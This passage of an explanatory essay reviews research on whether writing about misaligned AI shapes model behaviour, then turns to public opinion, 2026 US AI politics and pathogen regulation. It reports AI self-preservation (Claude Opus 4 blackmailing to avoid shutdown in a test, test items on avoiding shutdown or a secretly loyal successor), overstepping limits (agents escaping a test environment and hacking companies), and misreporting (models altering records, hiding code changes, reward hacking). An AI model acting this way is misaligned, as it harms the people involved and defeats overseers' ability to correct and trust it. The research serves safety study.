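The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The misaligned action, such as gaining resources or avoiding a shutdown, would always help with many different goals. An AI model wrote the questions from published work on AI safety, and based the one about the successor on a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

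The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents for them. These held-out questions test whether a model has learned something general about AI or only how AI behaves in the situations in the documents.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. It includes extra models trained on the invented documents only in midtraining, or only in a final stage that made up 1 percent of training. The post-training results are for models instructed to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

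| Training text | Base model, covered questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, covered questions | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining | 67 | 60 | 42 | 38 |
| Misaligned AI added at the very end | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
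| Aligned AI added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Aligned AI added in midtraining | 6 | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Aligned AI added at the very end | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Among the base models, the results for the four main mixes appear to support the hypothesis well, except that the harm from stories of misaligned AI did not carry over to the held-out questions. On the other questions, filtering reduced misaligned answers from 45 to 31 percent, stories of misaligned AI raised them to 51 percent, and stories of aligned AI cut them to 9 percent. On the held-out questions, the unfiltered model and the model with extra stories of misaligned AI both gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time, while stories of aligned AI cut the rate to 6 percent.

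A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The rise from 45 to 51 percent therefore means the added stories removed a slight average preference for the aligned action without creating a clear preference for the misaligned one. Clear preferences appeared only when the team added the stories late in training.

The filter removed most text about AI, good and neutral as well as bad, so the drop to 31 percent can't be attributed to removing the bad text alone. Its list of flagged terms included "transformer" (the design behind most language models) and "OpenAI" as well as names of fictional villains. One of the documents it removed was a news report about a public discussion of military AI ethics. On a separate personality test, the filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on unpleasant traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think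 the filtered model had probably learned little about how an AI should behave, which pushed its answers closer to chance.

The effect also depends on how closely the text resembles the test. The team added ordinary fiction featuring a virtuous AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which the hero has a loyal AI companion. The fiction worked much less well than the documents written around the test questions, even though there was more of it. If harmful stories work the same way, a novel about a killer robot would affect a model much less than thousands of short articles about an AI deceiving its developers in one particular situation.

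### Why the results after post-training complicate the headline

The last two columns matter most because people use models that have been through post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, which consisted of about two million example conversations followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. After that, the model with stories of misaligned AI throughout its training chose the misaligned action 21 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. On the held-out questions the gap was wider, at 15 percent against 31. The model also did better than the unfiltered one when the team left out the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

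This model was not one of the worst, as it should have been if stories about bad AI simply made models worse. The team suggests that a model which has seen a lot of bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, so post-training can suppress it more easily. Other researchers have found something similar with toxic language. If this is right, some text about dangerous AI makes models safer after post-training, and the paper's subtitle, *AI Discourse Causes Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment*, fits base models better than post-trained ones.

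But the late additions did lasting harm. Models that received the stories only in midtraining or at the very end chose the misaligned action 42 or 43 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. They also did worse on the held-out questions, despite training on only about a tenth as much invented text as the model trained on it throughout. The harm therefore seems to depend more on when a model is trained on the stories than on how many it is trained on.

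Most real writing about AI risk is scattered through ordinary web text, which is more like adding stories throughout training than adding them at the end. The results from adding stories at the end would matter more if a developer chose AI safety essays for midtraining because they were well written, without considering what else the model might learn from them.

Chance could also explain part of the pattern. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat their runs, which cost about $35,000 each, so they do not know how much two models trained on the same mix would differ. They also have no clear explanation for why the model given stories of misaligned AI throughout training became much better behaved early in midtraining, when the proportion of those stories had not changed.

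The benefits of positive stories were more consistent. They lasted through post-training and a further 728 million tokens of training on coding and multiple-choice questions. But positive stories lowered average scores on tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. They also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general.

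### Anthropic's explanation of blackmail

In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, an AI model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that an employee is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's best model, threatened to expose the affair in up to 96 percent of trials. In May 2026, Anthropic attributed this mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

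*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's more careful technical account, considers three explanations for the blackmail. Training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded it, the model might have generalised badly from some other part of post-training, or post-training might have left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned in pretraining. The paper concludes that the third was largely responsible. Almost all of the safety training at the time consisted of conversations, whereas in the test the model acted on its own and used tools such as email.

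Three findings support this conclusion. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, reports that a smaller version of the company's safety post-training reduced the bad behaviour only slightly before progress stopped. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that the effect of the safety training depended partly on the name. Researchers also trained a model on stories about admirable AI and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though none of the stories was about blackmail.

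Critics objected that these experiments do not isolate text about evil AI as the cause. The experiments make it likely that the behaviour came from pretraining, but pretraining text contains many other possible sources, such as stories without any AI in which a threatened employee discovers the boss's secret. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story. A reader of thrillers would expect the affair to matter later, whether or not the main character was an AI. The post says only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction.

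The success of the positive stories also does not identify the cause of the bad behaviour, because a remedy can work without reversing a problem's cause. In another experiment, the team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which it gave good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. Training on about three million tokens of these conversations reduced bad behaviour across three tests from 22 to about 1 percent. This does not imply that the model had misbehaved because the internet contained too little ethical advice.

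The stories provide some evidence for Anthropic's view, because they changed how the model behaved in a situation they never mentioned. A model's general expectations about AI can therefore affect whether it commits blackmail. To find out whether hostile descriptions of AI were the main source of this behavior, researchers would have to pretrain one model without them and another without a similar amount of text about human blackmailers, then give both the blackmail test. Tice and colleagues' models were too weak for tests in which a model acts on its own.

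Even if Anthropic's claim were correct, it would not mean that those who warn about AI had caused the problem, although some people on social media took it that way. Anthropic chose the training text and decided how to post-train the model, and most of the people who wrote the text had no idea that anyone would train a model on it.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completely avoided blackmail in this test. But in later simulations of ordinary use, Anthropic found models altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. These look more like workplace dishonesty than the way AI behaves in science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

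### Tests on larger models

Research on cheating also provides some of the best evidence that associations in text matter under realistic conditions. As *Alignment midtraining for animals* describes, Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on its training tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but not when it acted on its own. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad. The model learned to cheat because of the rewards, but what it had learned from text apparently affected how far the misbehaviour spread beyond cheating.

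The closest thing to a larger replication of Tice and colleagues' work was much less favourable to the hypothesis. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. OpenAI started with an already pretrained model instead of repeating the pretraining. It trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects, but left out safety training because that could have hidden the documents' effect.

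On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models came out in the expected order, but the differences were smaller and all three did much better than the original models. OpenAI reports that the harmful effect tended to disappear as the reasoning training went on. On tests less like the documents, it found no consistent harm at all:

- In tests based on conversation, which covered deception, harmful advice and blackmail, both models with extra documents did at least as well as the model without them.
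- In the blackmail test, the model with stories of aligned AI did best, but the model with stories of misaligned AI also did substantially better than the one with no added stories.
- In tests where the models acted on their own, for instance by attempting coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three did not differ significantly.

The blackmail result fits poorly with Anthropic's explanation, since the models blackmailed less after training on hundreds of millions of tokens about misbehaving AI. OpenAI also added the documents late in training, when such documents did the most harm in Tice and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, so it learns good behaviour more easily. It also raises the less reassuring possibility that the models became better at recognising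 tests.

OpenAI calls the results preliminary. It tried only one set of documents, and 340 million tokens may have been too few for a model of that size. The experiment gives little support to the idea that stories about bad AI make a modern model worse, and it also casts doubt on using stories about good AI to improve one.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly training documents can fix a model's motives in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which the model chooses ships for trading voyages. Some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then practised on cases where both motives led to the same choice, so the practice did not show which motive was correct. When the motives later conflicted,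 the models followed the one in their documents about 90 percent of the time.

The team then changed 164 of the 8,192 practice examples (2 percent) to favour the opposite motive. The model that had learned about the charter now followed it only 13 percent of the time, despite having trained on 190 million tokens of documents about it. The changed examples also weakened the effect of the documents about profit, reducing profitable choices from 92 to 46 percent.

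The experiment's invented world contains no evil AI, so it does not test Turner's hypothesis directly, but it does suggest when the hypothesis is most plausible. Text matters a lot if post-training is compatible with both good and bad motives, and very little if post-training contains even a few clear examples. A developer could therefore counteract harmful stories fairly easily in situations it thought to include in post-training. The stories remain a danger in situations it did not think of, and good stories may not help much there either. When Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the practice examples, the documents raised compliance with those rules from 19 to 53 percent in their largest model, but only from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller one.

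The type of post-training also affects the result. In one of the team's models, the charter documents made a difference of 34 percentage points when the model learned from worked examples, but only 8 points when it was rewarded for correct answers and did not reason first. Models that were allowed to reason sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the profitable ship anyway. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the benefits of their documents survived training with rewards. One likely reason is that they rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced what the documents taught, while OpenAI rewarded correct answers to problems unrelated to behaviour.

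### Whether people should stop writing about AI risk

After the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, in which a misaligned AI eventually takes control, some readers told the group not to discuss such scenarios because doing so might help cause them. The group's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values, since Claude does not behave like the Terminator and its faults, such as flattery, usually come from what its developers rewarded. The group expects post-training to matter even more as companies devote a larger share of their computing power to it.

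The group also discusses an earlier Anthropic experiment that seems to support the hypothesis. Researchers trained one version of Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats on tasks, and another on documents saying it never does. The first version cheated more. But the documents were far more prominent in its training than a web page would be, and every kind of post-training that dealt with the model's behaviour greatly reduced the cheating.

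The group argues that even if the hypothesis is true, one more scenario would make a negligible difference. For Tice and colleagues' models, a scenario of 10,000 words, or about 13,000 tokens, would be roughly one part in 40 million of the training text. The documents about misaligned AI that Tice's team added were as long as about 400,000 such scenarios, and adding them throughout training still left the finished model better behaved.

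The argument works for one writer but not necessarily for all writers together, because a million small contributions can have a large effect. Popular scenarios also get copied, summarised and discussed. Tice and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a fixed number of documents can influence a model regardless of how much other text it is trained on. If so, the documents' share of the total would be the wrong measure.

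Their filtered model gives a rough idea of what universal silence could achieve. Its training data contained almost no writing about AI, whether by novelists, journalists or AI companies. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 28 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without filtering. Safety advocates could achieve only a fraction of that reduction by falling silent, because films and novels about hostile machines would still exist. Unlike filtering, silence would also make developers less likely to learn about the faults they need to look for, including this one.

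Writers may have more reason to be careful when they describe a particular model. The AI Futures Project mentions an expert who was more concerned about documents naming a specific AI than about stories of AI in general, because a later model might identify with the named AI. In a similar case, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes repeated details from fictional scenarios the company had written for an earlier experiment, including the name of an imaginary chicken producer. Researchers who create thousands of false documents about a real model can keep them out of future training sets with little effect on public debate.

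### What developers can do with their training data

If stories about AI do harm models, developers can prevent it much more easily than writers can. The AI Futures Project argues that developers should clean their training data rather than ask everyone else to stop talking about dangerous AI. Turner had already proposed that developers could remove harmful documents, add more examples of good behaviour, or label documents during training so that the model learns to distinguish the harmful ones from the others.

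Tice and colleagues found that adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better than filtering. Adding filtering to these examples only reduced misaligned answers after post-training from 9 to 7 percent. Developers can also add the examples near the end of training, which takes less computing than starting again with a filtered data set.

Filtering also has drawbacks. A model that knows nothing about misalignment may be less useful for research on preventing it. One of the researchers wrote in the comments under *Alignment Pretraining*, a forum post presenting the same study, that the team did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI, partly because doing so would make models much worse at reasoning about AI. Filtering makes more sense for detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Tice and colleagues point out that these accounts could help a model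 infer when someone is watching, which is dangerous even if the model doesn't expect AI systems to misbehave.

Adding good examples could also backfire if developers relied on it too much. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the model that followed the charter only 13 percent of the time discussed and endorsed it in conversation about as readily as the model that followed it 90 percent of the time. A developer who checked only the models' statements about their values would have found almost no difference between them, and might have released the worse one with fewer precautions. Tests that required the models to make choices would have revealed the problem.

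## How warnings about AI affect the public and politicians

Most complaints about safety advocates' warnings concern their effect on people, not on language models. Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI is already doing. Others say that it doesn't move people to act, or that it provokes politicians and companies into opposing safety measures.

The evidence for these claims varies a lot in quality. Researchers have tested the claim about distraction in randomised experiments. The claim about mobilisation has weaker support, from a survey in which people compared messages but did not have to do anything. The claim about political reaction rests on the order of events in 2025 and 2026, which can't show that one event caused another. That claim matters most here, because provoking opposition to safety measures could make extinction more likely. Warnings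 that move nobody don't have that effect, and neither do warnings that draw attention away from job losses, though that distraction is harmful.

### Distraction from present harms

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that members of the UK House of Lords likewise thought fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

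Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first and third included only Americans, and the second included equal numbers of people from the United States and the United Kingdom. In each experiment, a control group read nothing. Everyone else read five headlines and their opening lines on a single topic, which was either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

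Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
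|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

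If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Most rose slightly, although only one increase was clearly more than chance. The exception was the drop of 0.42 points in the second study. Its corrected P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so it was reasonable to suspect distraction from that study alone. In the third, larger study, the same rating rose by 0.11. Based on the P value reported for that rise, the true change was probably between a fall of 0.18 and a rise of 0.40, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely.

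Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, even after reading about catastrophe. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which suggests that many did not take the existential scenarios literally.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence of how individuals respond to a few headlines, but weaker evidence of how they respond to years of news coverage. Participants could also give both kinds of danger the top score, whereas a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose between them. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly says that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The House of Lords was worried about policymakers,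 whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study.

News about biased software or fake videos might lead people to think of AI as an ordinary consumer problem and worry less about losing control of it. For extinction risk, this would matter more than warnings of extinction distracting people from immediate harms. The finding that such warnings do not reduce concern about immediate harms doesn't settle whether news about those harms reduces concern about extinction.

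### Whether warnings of extinction move people to act

People can rate AI as a greater risk on a questionnaire and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

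Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst on average. They ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, and only fourth even among people aged 18 to 24.

The Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations ran the study jointly. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction risk seriously and want the public to demand regulation, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction theme to fail. However, they were recommending a focus on jobs and children, which they already favoured because of Seismic's earlier surveys, and they presented the message test as confirmation.

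The method can only rank messages against one another. One theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive, and without a control group the test can't show whether a warning about extinction makes people more or less likely to act than no message at all. The test also didn't count signed petitions. Three messages are too few to represent a theme. A single unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and a better warning about extinction might have scored higher than the three in the test. There is also some doubt about jobs, the winning theme, because people in focus groups cared about jobs but rarely thought of them as a political matter, and often felt that it was up to them to retrain.

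Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak response to warnings about extinction. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. All three come from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI. They also use Google searches as a rough measure of interest. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base when scientists published their statement on extinction in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

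The paper therefore recommends campaigning on jobs and children first. Public pressure could then lead to rules such as independent audits and testing before release, which would also help against catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that such a campaign might produce only parental controls, which would satisfy the public without reducing the larger danger. Dickens feared that a modest law might do the same.

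A warning can also succeed without persuading the general public if it persuades a few influential people, such as employees of AI companies. Many of these employees took a public position in 2026.

### The letter, the essay and the White House

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On the first day, 1,134 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

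Besides arguments about risk, the signatories had a recent incident on their minds. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident shook Sam Altman, who later said that companies might have to pace AI development. Some employees had presumably been worried for years and others may have changed their minds that week, but we can't tell from the number of signatures how many were in each group.

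Amodei went further in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman and Elon Musk backed him, but President Trump rejected the idea almost at once. Trump said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). In another statement, he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

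These remarks were plainly a response to the warnings, but the policy behind them was older. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the federal government's moves against state AI laws:

- In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.
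- On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a proposed statement that federal rules override some state AI laws.

All three came before the letter and the essay, so neither could have caused them. They might have been a reaction to earlier warnings, or to state laws that those warnings inspired. But Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes Trump's position largely to rivalry with China, which would exist even if nobody had warned about extinction. If Trump would have refused to slow AI anyway, the essay failed to persuade him but did not backfire.

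Two weeks after dismissing the warnings, Trump signed the voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits. Blaming the essay for his remarks because they came soon after it would mean crediting it with the accord too, though the hacking incidents could also explain the accord. Signing it did not change his general position. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he again promised to oppose rules that would stifle AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), although he added that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

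Better evidence that warnings backfire would be a safety measure that the White House had planned before September and dropped because of the essay, or a government AI project that officials sped up after hearing how powerful the technology might become. Palladium predicted that kind of speed-up. Trump's remark about winning fits the prediction, but his administration's AI Action Plan already favoured acceleration, as Trippenbach and colleagues noted in 2025.

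### Money in the midterm elections

Organised opposition to AI regulation also began before the warnings of 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces it to August 2025, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and some of the company's investors funded Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It was modelled on a cryptocurrency group that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones. Some months later, supporters of stricter rules set up a rival network, Public First. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

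The most expensive contest between Leading the Future and Public First was the June primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One of the Democratic candidates, Alex Bores, had written New York's AI safety law. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. This is the clearest example of a safety effort provoking a political reaction, because his law was the obvious reason to single him out. But the reaction was to regulation that would bind companies, and the same companies might have fought a privacy law just as hard, so the contest is little evidence about the effect of talking about extinction.

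The attack on Bores also hurt the attackers. According to NDTV Profit, it mobilised safety advocates, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

NDTV Profit gives these totals for the whole campaign:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
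|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is misleading, because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. Its allies spent more on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina than on any other general-election candidate, and she lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Some of the winners may also not support the group's aims. For example, it spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who went on to endorse state AI regulation.

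Voters had become wary of AI by the 2026 midterms. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two, it is hard to know which one respondents had in mind. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, emphasises anger over data centres, and voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict them.

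This fits the message test fairly well, because a data centre is a large building near someone's home, while most people have met the idea of extinction only in films or the news. Campaigners can raise both issues, however. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, complained of "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own products might end humanity. He was using the companies' warnings as a reason to distrust the companies. That could help to pass safety laws, or it could lead voters to treat the warnings as another thing to dislike about the industry.

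Nobody can tell from the election result how much any of this mattered. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but the election was also about Trump, and they won in places where neither network had spent much.

### Whether AI safety is becoming a partisan issue

If warnings made AI safety one party's cause, they could make laws harder to pass even while increasing overall support. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats' new majority at 56 to 44, so they will need at least four Republican votes. Trump can also veto any bill they pass.

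There are some signs of a partisan split. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats across the country campaigning against the AI industry. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, proposed the strictest bill in Congress, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The more moderate FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits, began with one sponsor from each party. As of 1 December, its Democratic sponsor was rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without the Republican sponsor, who has not agreed to the changes.

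Other evidence suggests the opposite. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The ban covered every kind of AI law, including those that protect children, so the vote doesn't prove that 99 senators were worried about losing control of AI. In November 2026, two Democrats and a Republican launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members. Republicans in some states are also working on AI safety. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents.

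The parties in Congress seem to disagree less about whether frontier developers need rules than about how strict those rules should be and whether states may go further. Republican legislators have not always followed Trump. But politicians' votes and alliances are poor evidence of how warnings affect voters, because politicians also respond to donors, party leaders and their own states' interests.

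The two studies of public opinion provide only a little evidence on whether warnings divide people by party. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology, but they report average effects across all participants. If a warning made conservatives less worried and progressives more worried, the average might hardly move. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while messages about existential risk did badly with almost every group. That suggests indifference in both parties more than a divide between them. However, the test took place in October 2025, before the president attacked the people giving the warnings.

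An experiment could separate the effect of a warning from the effect of who gives it. Researchers would show Republicans and Democrats the same text, telling some that it came from Amodei and others that it came from a Republican senator, and show a control group no text. It would also help to interview the same voters repeatedly before and after September 2026. If Republicans' concern held steady after Amodei's essay and fell only after Trump spoke, they were probably following Trump, and different wording would have made little difference.

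## What safety rules have done in other fields and in the first AI laws

Governments have regulated other dangerous technologies for decades, so researchers can measure what happened under the rules. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* cites research ethics boards as an example of misdirected effort and environmental review as an example of favouritism, in one sentence each. Readers who disagreed cited aviation. The closest parallel to AI safety work is probably research on germs that terrorists could use.

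### Research on dangerous pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail. No law prevented him from owning them. He had used a false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory, and the supplier became suspicious only when he called to complain that the vials were late. Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car.

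Congress responded in 1996 with a law that led to a register of everyone who shipped or received the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to several addresses, causing 22 cases of anthrax and 5 deaths. Two further laws, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002, made laboratories register even if they only possessed a select agent. The laws also barred some people from handling these agents, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction, and required the government to check everyone else who sought access.

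According to Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, the critics Casadevall and Relman soon proposed that the rules might hinder research on vaccines and treatments, and so leave society more vulnerable to both attacks and natural epidemics. Similarly, in the story of Alice, her safety work stops while she completes a checklist. A laboratory has to handle anthrax to defend people against it, just as a researcher has to run a model to find its dangerous abilities.

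Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for this damage in the scientific literature. They compared papers published before and after 2002 on two regulated microbes, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover. They also separated the papers that needed live, virulent microbes from those that did not. The table shows the number of research papers per million dollars of funding.

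| Microbe | Regulated | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 35% |

Research became more expensive even in the control field, where the rules did not apply. If anthrax research had followed the control's trend, it would have produced about 11 papers per million dollars after 2002. It produced 3, so each paper cost about 3.7 times as much as expected. Ebola research would have produced about 9 papers per million dollars but produced 6, so each paper cost about 1.5 times as much as expected.

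The rules don't explain the whole drop in papers per dollar. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not consider what kind of research the laboratories were doing, or the rising cost of buying laboratory animals and keeping them in high-security buildings. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Funding for research on the regulated microbes rose after the attacks, and a sudden increase can itself lower the number of papers per dollar, because new teams take years to publish. Morse is not neutral, however, because he worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps to enforce the rules, and had co-chaired the committee that designed the first version.

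Scientists' accounts suggest that the rules explain at least part of the cost. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of researchers in the field said they had used research money for security upgrades, and more than 20 percent said the rules were affecting their collaborations. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that some scientists told Dias's team that paperwork had doubled the time their work took. They had to record exact volumes even when moving drops of a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, needed about a month to get clearance for a top-security laboratory in 1998. A decade later, new staff waited six to nine months just to start training in a less secure one. But the Army added its own rules, so civilian laboratories may have had shorter delays.

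Research still grew overall, with more papers each year and new scientists entering the field, although many soon left. Dias and colleagues had expected the work to become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions, but more organisations took part and they collaborated more. This counts against the story of Barbara and Brian, in which rules push research into a few well-connected organisations, though the new money may have offset any such pressure.

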